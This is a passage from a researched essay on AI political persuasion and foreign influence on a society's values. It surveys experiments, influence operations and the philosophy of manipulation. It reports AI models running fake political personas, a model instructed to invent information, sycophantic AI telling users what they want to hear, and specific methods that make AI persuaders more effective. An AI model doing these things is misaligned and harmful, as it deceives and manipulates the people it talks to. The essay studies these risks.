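Russia's money and messages failed to change the government, but it's unclear how much the countermeasures contributed. The governing party had also won the presidential election in November 2024, when the countermeasures were much weaker. Some of them, such as the late exclusions, may have denied the opposition votes that had nothing to do with foreign money.

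### Influence operations that use AI

Some of the messages in Moldova were written with AI. In September 2025 a BBC reporter joined a secret network that promised participants about $170 a month to post pro-Russian messages on TikTok and Facebook, and told them to write the posts with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to Shor and counted at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views since January, nearly ten per resident. But a view can last only a second, and many may have come from repeat viewers or from abroad.

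AI developers have documented other cases by examining accounts they shut down. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when they should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In June 2025 OpenAI reported a Russian operation that had written German posts about that year's federal election. Its X account had about 27,000 followers and its Telegram channel fewer than 2,000.

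OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts working against critics of the Chinese government. Hashtags attacking Takaichi did appear online, so the operators evidently went ahead without ChatGPT's plan.

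None of these reports measures whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Developers can see how people use their models but not how readers respond, and they can report only the operations they catch. The closest evidence comes from a study of a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. Morgan Wack and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that the site then published more than twice as many articles on a wider range of subjects. Americans who read samples in a survey found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

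Cheaper articles help an operation only if a shortage of articles was holding it back. In the Twitter data, 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts that reached people's feeds, which suggests that operations lack accounts that people follow. Large numbers of new articles might still reach people through chatbots that draw on them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network of websites a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found false claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered.

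AI may be more persuasive in one-on-one conversations, since chatbots have moved opinions by much more than 0.13 points in controlled experiments. None of the operations above is known to have held long private conversations with large numbers of voters.

### From survey answers to societies

A message that shifts survey answers has a smaller effect on a country as a whole. Suppose a message from E moves the people who see it by 4 points, reaches a quarter of R's population, and keeps half its effect until election day. The average shift across R on election day is then half a point, before anyone in R responds. E can repeat the message, but R's own parties, newspapers and families also repeat theirs.

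Answering a survey question also takes almost no effort and commits nobody to anything. To give up R's language or leave its church, a person has to change habits and perhaps disappoint their parents, which is much easier if the neighbors are doing the same. A shift of a few points in opinion, spread thinly across a country, may never bring enough people together to start such a change. When neighbors do move at once, as in East Germany, opinions can shift by 30 points in ten weeks, but only because the choices people have are different.

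Deeper attitudes can lag far behind institutions. Unification replaced East Germany's government, currency and school curriculum with the West's. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that in the years afterwards, easterners were still much more likely than westerners to want the state to provide for people. The gap was narrowing, partly because older easterners were dying, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take 20 to 40 years to close.

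However, E can sometimes succeed without changing a society if it wins one vote whose result stays in force after people change their minds again. Moldova's referendum would have gone the other way if about 5,300 people had switched sides.

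## How persuasive AI is in controlled experiments

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, people rate how much they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to chat with an AI that argues for the statement or to join a comparison group that chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything but the conversation. If the average rating rises from 50 to 62 among people who chatted with the persuasive AI and from 50 to 51 in the comparison group, the persuasive effect is 11 percentage points.

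An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 points, or that one person in five moved by 55 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 11% of people changed sides.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported the work. In each typed conversation, a listener discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

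The human persuaders came from five groups:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
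| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | another 8 hours, studying the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | | | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and competed for a £1,000 prize, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each lay persuader and debater, and none was as high as the AI's average. Among listeners who began against the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

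Eight hours of coaching raised the persuasive effect of 43 of the debaters by only one point, which may be chance. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims.

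Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while an AI message averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and a minute and a half per message, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

In the last experiment, eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise real money for the same charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

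### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, 2,782 of the listeners re-rated the proposals they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%. Both figures are rough, since the AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, and nearly a third of the listeners didn't take part. When the people from the charity experiment received another pound after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

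Most of the loss in persuasive effect probably happens early. In an earlier study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none would remain by the tenth month. The two studies used different models and mostly different issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the loss slows down. Perhaps a few people are lastingly convinced while the rest return to their original views.

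With decay this fast, E would do best to hold its conversations in the week before a vote.

### The number of claims

The AI's speed seems to have mattered because it let the AI say more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the 13 kinds of human and AI persuader in the first two experiments. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in their persuasive effects, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

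These experiments don't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, listeners were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

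But false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive by themselves. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information. It made more false claims than the same model under ordinary instructions to inform, but was no more persuasive. False claims look more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly. When a version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

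That study was much larger, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and it compared several ways of making an AI more persuasive:

- Telling the model to give facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.
- Giving it information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point on average.
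- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.
- Choosing the best of at least 12 draft replies, with the help of a second model trained to predict which would persuade most, raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9.

The last result means a persuader doesn't need the largest models. The researchers estimate that combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate.

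The evidence that the number of claims matters for persuasion is weaker outside these two studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the instruction to argue from information with newer models and 19,145 people, and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by only 11 percentage points with it, compared with 20 points when simply told to persuade. In a separate analysis of the conversations, citing sources and numbers was not clearly linked to persuasion, but urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was strongly linked to it. Chen and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random, so an AI may have urged action mainly on people it had already partly convinced.

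Even the experiment that slowed the AI reduced its word count, speed and number of claims together, so their effects can't be separated. Making many claims is a good explanation of how AI beat the debaters, but not a rule for every model.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election campaign. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved the other side's voters by two to four points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports the larger shift, 3.9 points, among Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, while Science News' *Chatbots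 spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the larger shift among Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary on the study. PsyPost reports that the chatbots lost more than half their effect when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. This supports the findings of Hackenburg's team. But Chen and colleagues point out that a chatbot barred from mentioning facts is probably worse at conversation in general.

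Few Americans in the study changed how they planned to vote. Most only felt warmer toward the candidate they opposed. Opinions moved further on a policy question, whether to legalize psychedelic drugs, with an average shift of 10 to 14 points according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Ordinary campaign contact had also moved voters more on ballot measures than in races between parties.

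Joshua Kalla helped to find that such contact moves votes by about 0.13 points, and he is also one of the three researchers who compared the newer models. His two sets of results are not directly comparable, so they do not show that AI is a hundred times as persuasive as a canvasser. The 0.13 is an effect on votes, mostly measured days or weeks after uninvited contact from a stranger. The AI experiments measure opinions within minutes, among people the researchers paid to complete the whole conversation.

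Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing a campaign video and an AI chat in the same survey. The video, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds, argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It raised support for the policy by 13.5 points, and the AI chat raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared with the researchers' estimate of 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier survey. Some of the AI's lead may come from the extra time, since a conversation of seven exchanges takes much longer than a one-minute video. In both of their experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

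AI's advantage over human persuaders is recent. A review of 121 experiments with 53,977 people found no difference between the two in their effect on attitudes, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* Studies disagree on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. In the much larger *Science* study, a conversation had 41% more effect than a 200-word message from the same model with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5.

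Cost may matter to a campaign as much as persuasive effect. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more easily, because most voters won't start a long political conversation with a chatbot.

### Opinions and actions

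E may want R's citizens to act, for example by voting or marching, and changing their opinions may not be the best way to get them to do it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

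The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. Arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others did best, with 23.7. (With only eight strategies, a real but moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed.)

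Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So E's chatbots might get existing sympathizers in R to act without changing anyone's mind, which wouldn't show up in an opinion poll. But signing a petition is easy, and the study doesn't show that an AI could get people to do anything that required much effort or sacrifice.

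### Warnings and second opinions

An AI loses much of its persuasive effect when people are told that it intends to persuade them and how. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The effect stayed at about 13 points when a card shown beforehand told them only that they were talking to an AI, but fell to 6.3 points when the card also disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its methods. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the conversation also gave some protection.

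Neither result means that people are immune. The participants in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still shifted their views. And a hostile persuader wouldn't show the card unless R could force it to. On the other hand, the participants in the disclosure experiment had to complete at least two exchanges, whereas in ordinary life many people might read the card and close the window.

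A second AI can also make the first less persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people in Japan heard an AI argue about eating habits, most of them alongside a second AI that played another listener. When the second AI remained unconvinced, people changed their attitudes less than those who heard the first AI alone. This is far from a contest in which R's AI and E's AI argue opposite sides with the same person. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on political opinions, although it would test most directly whether a society can defend itself with its own AI.

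### Moral judgments

Most of these studies concern policies, on which many people have no firm view. Two small ones from 2026 deal with morality. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas and discussed them a week later with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued that certain rules always hold, and the other that the best action is the one with the best overall consequences. The researchers scored each person separately on the two ways of thinking, so one score could rise without the other falling.

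Each version of the AI raised only the score for the view it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) on the rules score and 0.98 on the consequences score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size.

No group in this experiment discussed the dilemmas with a neutral AI, so some of the change may have come just from thinking hard about them, though that wouldn't explain why the two groups changed in different ways. A more serious problem is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, and may have remembered their last verdicts without changing their principles. Lyu and colleagues report that in a second experiment the change carried over to opinions on public policy.

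Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a participant had judged an act harshly, and for strictness if they had judged it mildly. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later they had moved a little further, to 7.0 and 4.7, but this additional change was small enough to be chance. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed what it was doing.

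The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues say their checks rule this out as the explanation. Even if they do, the sample of 53 people, 47 of whom came back, is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

Judging nepotism more or less harshly is also a fairly minor change in a person's values, since they can still keep their religion, their loyalty to R and their ideas about how to raise children.

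### Years of contact

A single conversation can't show the effect of talking to E's AI every day, as R's citizens might. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject, each adds 13 points, and the person loses 60% of the total between conversations. The shift would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 just before the next. It would settle higher if forgetting slowed down. These figures assume that later conversations work as well as the first, but by then the listener may have heard all the arguments or learned to distrust them.

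Researchers have begun to study repeated conversations. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italians each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. The public dataset can be used to study how beliefs change from week to week. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a month-long experiment with daily conversations, but it studies whether people come to prefer confiding in an AI rather than in another person, not their politics.

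Trust in a chatbot may grow over time, even when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every group felt closer to the chatbot from one session to the next, thought it more competent and told it more about themselves. When chatbots have been instructed to persuade, participants have mostly had no earlier relationship with them or with the human experts they outperformed. A friend or a priest might be more persuasive than a champion debater, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for three years might be more persuasive than a new one.

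No experiment has followed people through years of contact with a persuasive AI, or covered a whole population, where people also talk to one another and opponents respond. None has tried to change core values, such as faith or national loyalty, and then checked whether people lived differently. The closest evidence on long exposure across a whole population is still the research on television in Brazil and East Germany.

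## Which changes of values count as a loss

Experiments on persuasion can measure how far people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. Suppose a doctor in E writes a book that persuades people in R to stop beating schoolchildren. A foreigner has changed R's values, but hardly anyone would call it a loss. If every change counted as a loss, even changes that came from learning something would count.

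### The case that absorption is a harm

People who regret the absorption of a small society usually rely on three disputable claims: that the society had values worth keeping, that outside pressure changed them, and that its members would not have endorsed the change if they had thought it through.

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), doubted that every small people has much worth keeping. He thought it was obviously better for a Breton or a Basque to become a French citizen and share in the ideas of a more advanced people than to "sulk on his own rocks", and he thought the same of the Welsh and the Scottish Highlanders in Britain. He believed that mixing peoples was good for humanity because it combined their strengths, and that enough examples of the old types would survive anyway.

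Mill did require the larger nation to admit the smaller one on equal terms and govern it with tolerable justice. He also called Macedonia's absorption of Greece one of the greatest misfortunes in history, because the less advanced people had won by force. So Mill cared a great deal which culture was better, and he trusted himself to judge.

Mill's judgment was uneven. He claimed that English misrule in Ireland had ended nearly a generation earlier, though he was writing less than ten years after a famine that killed about a million people. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom 61 years after he wrote this. He was right that few Bretons wanted to leave France, but the number of Breton speakers fell from about a million around 1900 to about 200,000 by 2018, most of them over 60. French schools had punished children for speaking Breton, so this wasn't the free absorption Mill had in mind.

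The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), suggests starting more cautiously, by presuming that any culture that has shaped a whole society for a long time has something important to offer everyone. We then have to test this presumption by studying the culture, which may change our own standards. Someone who judges an Indian raga by the rules of European keyboard music will miss what is good about it. Taylor denies that any culture has a right to a favorable verdict from this study. This gives R a reason to find out what its customs are good for before they disappear, but it doesn't prove that they are worth keeping.

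Outside pressure alone is a poor reason to count a change of values as a loss, because outside influence is everywhere. R's religion may have arrived with missionaries from E a thousand years ago, and its followers now defend it as their own. The reason is stronger if "pressure" means that E made the old values harder to keep, for example because E's companies won't hire anyone who observes R's day of rest. But some of R's workers may welcome a reason to stop observing it.

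It's unclear whose reflection should count. R's people in 1950 might have rejected a change that their grandchildren endorse after equally careful thought. Letting the grandparents decide makes every moral advance that would have shocked them a loss, while letting the grandchildren decide means successful indoctrination is never a loss, because the people who went through it approve of it. Nobody can carry out the reflection test in full, and people may reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first.

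### Judging how the change happened

Judging how a change came about is easier than judging whether the new values are better. One can ask whether the earlier society would have approved of the process (even if it disliked the result), whether people heard the counterarguments, whether the change depended on deceit, and whether it can be undone.

| Change in R | Would earlier R approve of the process? | Counterarguments heard? | Dependent on deceit? | Can it be undone? |
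| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After two years of debate over the doctor's book, parliament bans beating in schools | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by another vote |
| E pays people $300 each to vote for a permanent treaty | No | Perhaps, but the money decided | Not necessarily | No |
| Young people move to E for better pay | Yes, if R allows emigration | Yes, from their parents | No, if the jobs are as advertised | By them at first, hardly by their children |
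| A man joins a church from E because of invented stories about miraculous cures | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, though it gets harder as he makes friends there |
| Shops open on R's day of rest to compete with E's, and over 60 years the custom dies | Nobody proposed it | No | No | In law, yes, but habits have changed |

The ban on beating passes every test, even if R's grandparents would have hated it.

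The purchased vote, like the votes bought in Moldova, may not change anyone's values. But R has lost control of a decision, and this is serious because the treaty is permanent. With an exit clause, R could vote again after the money ran out. A test for deceit would miss this case, because the buyers may be open about what they are doing.

It matters whether the convert's belief still depends on the false stories. If he learns that the cures were invented and stays because he has come to love the services, deceit began the change but no longer sustains it. We can test this by telling him the truth and seeing whether he stays. A country can run a similar test after a referendum won with false claims, if it can hold another one.

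The slow drift is the hardest case. Nobody argued for giving up the day of rest, so nobody had occasion to argue against it. Perhaps nobody ever chose the day of rest either. R can still ask its people whether they want it back. If most do, but no shopkeeper can afford to close while the others stay open, R has lost something by its present standards, and a law could restore it. If they don't, it is hard to say who has lost anything.

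Two of these criteria are weaker than they look. One is whether the earlier R would have disapproved of how the change came about. An R that didn't let women speak in public would disapprove of any debate in which they took part. The other is whether the change can be undone, which affects how bad a mistake would be but doesn't show that the change was a mistake. A country that abolishes slavery in a way that no later parliament can reverse has lost nothing worth having. Deceit and unheard counterarguments are better signs of a loss, because they cast doubt on a change whatever one thinks of the old values.

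### Survival and the right to leave

The young people who move to E deceive nobody, and they have heard their parents' objections for years. But if enough of them go, R will disappear. R can lose something, perhaps the last speakers of a dialect, without anyone having wronged it. The question is whether the young people have an obligation to R because its survival depends on them.

Taylor thinks that a culture's survival can be a legitimate goal for a government. His example is Quebec, where laws kept French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools and required businesses with more than 50 employees to operate in French. Taylor says that such policies "actively seek to create members of the community", since they aim to ensure that future generations will still think of themselves as French speakers. In his view, they therefore do more than keep French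 available to people who want it, as a government might protect clean air.

He accepts this on two conditions. The government must respect people who don't share the goal and leave fundamental rights alone, such as liberty, free speech and the practice of religion. He considers the language of shop signs a lesser matter, which the government may regulate if it has a strong reason. Canada's Supreme Court took a slightly different position. It struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in other languages, but the judges thought the province could reasonably have required French on every sign.

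*Multiculturalism*, the volume that contains Taylor's essay, includes two replies to this view. Jürgen Habermas holds that people have individual rights to associate freely and not to suffer discrimination, but that these rights don't guarantee any culture's survival. He argues that protecting a culture like an endangered species would take away its members' freedom to revise or reject their inherited identity. Kwame Anthony Appiah agrees with Taylor that a government may pursue some collective goals, but doesn't think a culture's survival through indefinite future generations is one of them.

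Taylor's argument is strongest for language, because nobody can keep a language alive alone, and weaker for beliefs that one person can hold without company. Quebec's school laws also shape what children will want, much as E's television does, but parents in Quebec can vote out the government responsible. All of this gives R a reason to make staying attractive, but no good reason to keep a grown daughter at home against her will.

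### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Lies are easy to classify once exposed, but much other influence falls between honest argument and force. Robert Noggle writes in *Manipulation in politics* (2021) that distinguishing manipulation from other forms of power is both important and difficult.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by AI, uses the common distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Someone persuaded rationally understands why she changed her mind and stands by the change, whereas someone who discovers that she has been manipulated feels tricked.

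This definition fails in ordinary cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because they are obvious to their targets. If it includes any influence other than giving reasons, dressing up for a job interview counts. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which causes false beliefs or unwarranted emotions, but this leaves out nagging. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out swindlers who never pressure anyone. Counting both trickery and pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common.

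Persuasion that uses only true statements is especially hard to classify. Suppose a chatbot from E truthfully tells a young engineer in R that engineers in E earn twice as much and see a doctor sooner, but doesn't mention that rents there are three times as high.

Hugh Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a purer version of this, in which the persuader means well. He calls it rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

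1. The persuader wants to convince you of something.
2. The persuader sincerely believes it and thinks the evidence supports it.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that you would probably take as evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves that fact out, for fear that it would mislead you.
5. You have no strong reason to expect this.

Breakey gives the example of a woman arguing for abortion rights who avoids mentioning certain facts about fetal development. She thinks these facts are irrelevant but expects them to sway the man she is talking to. Breakey thinks leaving them out is usually wrong, even if her conclusion is correct, because she is making up the man's mind for him. It also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it works only while the man doesn't know about it. The resulting belief is fragile too, and the man may lose both it and his trust in her when he comes across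 the missing facts.

But nobody can mention everything. Breakey allows a persuader who is short of time to give only the points she thinks matter most. He also excuses lawyers, salespeople and politicians, because their listeners expect one side of the story. The same list of true facts can therefore be honest or manipulative, depending on the speaker's motives and the listener's expectations, which can't be inferred from the list alone. Jones and Bergen also suspect there may be no clear line where people use facts selectively. AI persuaders are even harder to judge, because Breakey's conditions require both belief and intention, and researchers disagree about whether language models have either.

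The disclosure experiment comes close to a sunlight test. The chatbot lost about half its effect once people knew its aim and methods. Perhaps that half depended on people not knowing them, but a warning may also lead people to discount good arguments.

A society can deal with selective facts more easily than a single listener can, because it doesn't have to work out what E's persuaders intended. If a newspaper in R reports the rents in E, the engineer learns what the persuaders left out. The same standard applies to R's own government. If it hides E's wages to keep young people at home, their loyalty depends on their not hearing the counterarguments, just as much as a conversion by E's chatbot would.

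### Restraint for the sake of thinking

R might hold back from expanding because it hasn't yet decided what is worth wanting and would like time to think. To do that thinking, it has to stay open to good arguments from E, including arguments that R is wrong about basic things. But it can't always tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive. The engineer will soon find out about the rents if she moves to E, but if an argument changes her view of what she owes her parents, she can only check it by thinking further, and the argument has already affected how she thinks.

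The experiment with moral dilemmas shows the problem on a small scale, since the chatbot arguing for fixed rules and the one arguing for the best consequences both won people over. Unless both views are partly right, at least one group was persuaded by an argument that wasn't good, and its members had no obvious way to tell.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes worried about this on a much larger scale. Even if developers solved the alignment problem in the narrow sense that no AI system was plotting against its users, persuasive AI could still distort how people reflect on their values. One reason is that developers can easily ask people whether an answer convinced them, but struggle to find experts who can check whether it was correct. AI systems trained on their users' approval will also tend to tell people what they want to hear. In that case R's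 values might not move at all, because its people would keep hearing better and better arguments for what they already believed. Barnes thought that even careful efforts to keep AI truthful could lock in existing biases.

Barnes also pointed out that a persuader can succeed without convincing anyone permanently, as long as people trust it more than their other sources and come back before the effect wears off. The fading of persuasive effects that researchers have since measured would then offer little protection. She was unsure how seriously to take all this, and guessed that the danger was about a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

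A reader of Barnes's essay replied that the gap between convincing people and being right is hardest to close in philosophy. Philosophers can ask whether an argument persuaded someone as easily as anyone else can, but they don't agree on what makes an answer correct. R may have to decide on its values without an agreed standard of correctness.

MacAskill worries that concentrated power would end the public debate behind much moral progress, in which people have to defend their views to each other. One reader of his 2025 proposals for the period after AGI replied that this debate might end even if power stayed dispersed, because AI built to persuade could replace it and break whatever has made it work, which nobody understands well.

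Experiments so far give that forecast mixed support. Inventing information didn't make a model more persuasive, so honest debaters might not have to lose. But listeners seldom caught false factual claims, and much of a moral argument consists of claims that nobody can check. Schools also change how people reflect, by making them better at arguing, and few people would want R to close its schools to protect its thinking.

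MacAskill would like AI advisers that don't flatter people and nudge them toward their better impulses, at least when the stakes are high. This might well improve on flattery, but if R hasn't decided which impulses are better, it would leave part of that decision to whoever trains the adviser.

As a precaution, R could have an equally skilled persuader argue the opposite case to a similar group. If both groups' views shift about equally, the size of the shift is not evidence of who is right. R could also vote twice on any basic change, a year apart, since most of the effect of a single AI conversation is gone after 5 to 10 months. Neither precaution helps much if people consult the same AI adviser every day, because the effect has no time to fade and the adviser may also be the one explaining the opposite case to them.

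## Whether AI persuasion favors the side trying to change another society's values

Persuasion is offense-dominant if E can permanently change R's values for less than it would cost R to prevent or reverse the change. The change must be permanent because E might shift opinion in R easily but then have to keep spending to hold it there.

The costs also depend on how evenly the two countries are matched. E may have better AI than R, or R may have equally good AI but refuse to use it on people, perhaps because its citizens find mass persuasion degrading. R can remove these disadvantages by buying better AI or dropping its refusal. One country may also be right about the matter in dispute, which could make its case easier to argue. If E is right, R can't remove that disadvantage in a similar way.

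### A steady push against steady forgetting

Suppose E's campaign moves average opinion in R by u points every month, and a fraction r of any shift remains a month later. A shift of S points this month becomes r·S + u next month. It stops growing when forgetting takes away exactly as much as the campaign adds, which happens at

S = u / (1 − r)

In the follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in about ten months. About 15% of it remained, which implies that r is roughly 0.83 a month (0.83^10 ≈ 0.15). At that rate, a push of 1 point a month sustains a shift of just under 6 points (1/0.17). If the campaign stops, half of the shift disappears in under four months and nearly 90% within a year.

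On these figures E has to keep campaigning every month to hold its 6-point shift. If it stops, opinions drift back toward whatever R's families, schools and newspapers produce, even if R does nothing. If R runs its own campaign, the effect subtracts from E's, so a push of half a point a month from R cuts E's lasting shift to about 3 points.

Even a shift of 1 point a month takes a large campaign. If a conversation moves the listener by 13 points, E has to talk to one adult in 13 every month. In a country with 10 million adults, that means about 770,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, or 180,000 hours. AI makes these conversations cheap for E, but R's citizens still have to spend that time on them.

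The formula assumes that the effect on opinion fades by the same fraction every month, which is probably wrong. With an r of 0.83, 83% of the effect would remain after one month, but in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% did. If 40% remains after one month and 15% after ten, the effect shrinks by about a tenth each month after the first, and a push of 1 point a month holds a shift of 4.8 points. So the estimate doesn't depend much on exactly how the effect fades. The margin of error in the follow-up survey matters more, because within it the shift could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 points.

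It would matter a great deal if some of the shift never faded. Suppose that 14% of the shift from each push is permanent, because a few listeners are convinced for life. After ten years of monthly pushes, the permanent part alone would be about 17 points and still rising, and R would gain nothing by waiting. A survey after ten months can't be used to distinguish a partly permanent shift from one that fades slowly.

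The formula also assumes that repeated pushes add up, which is still an open question.

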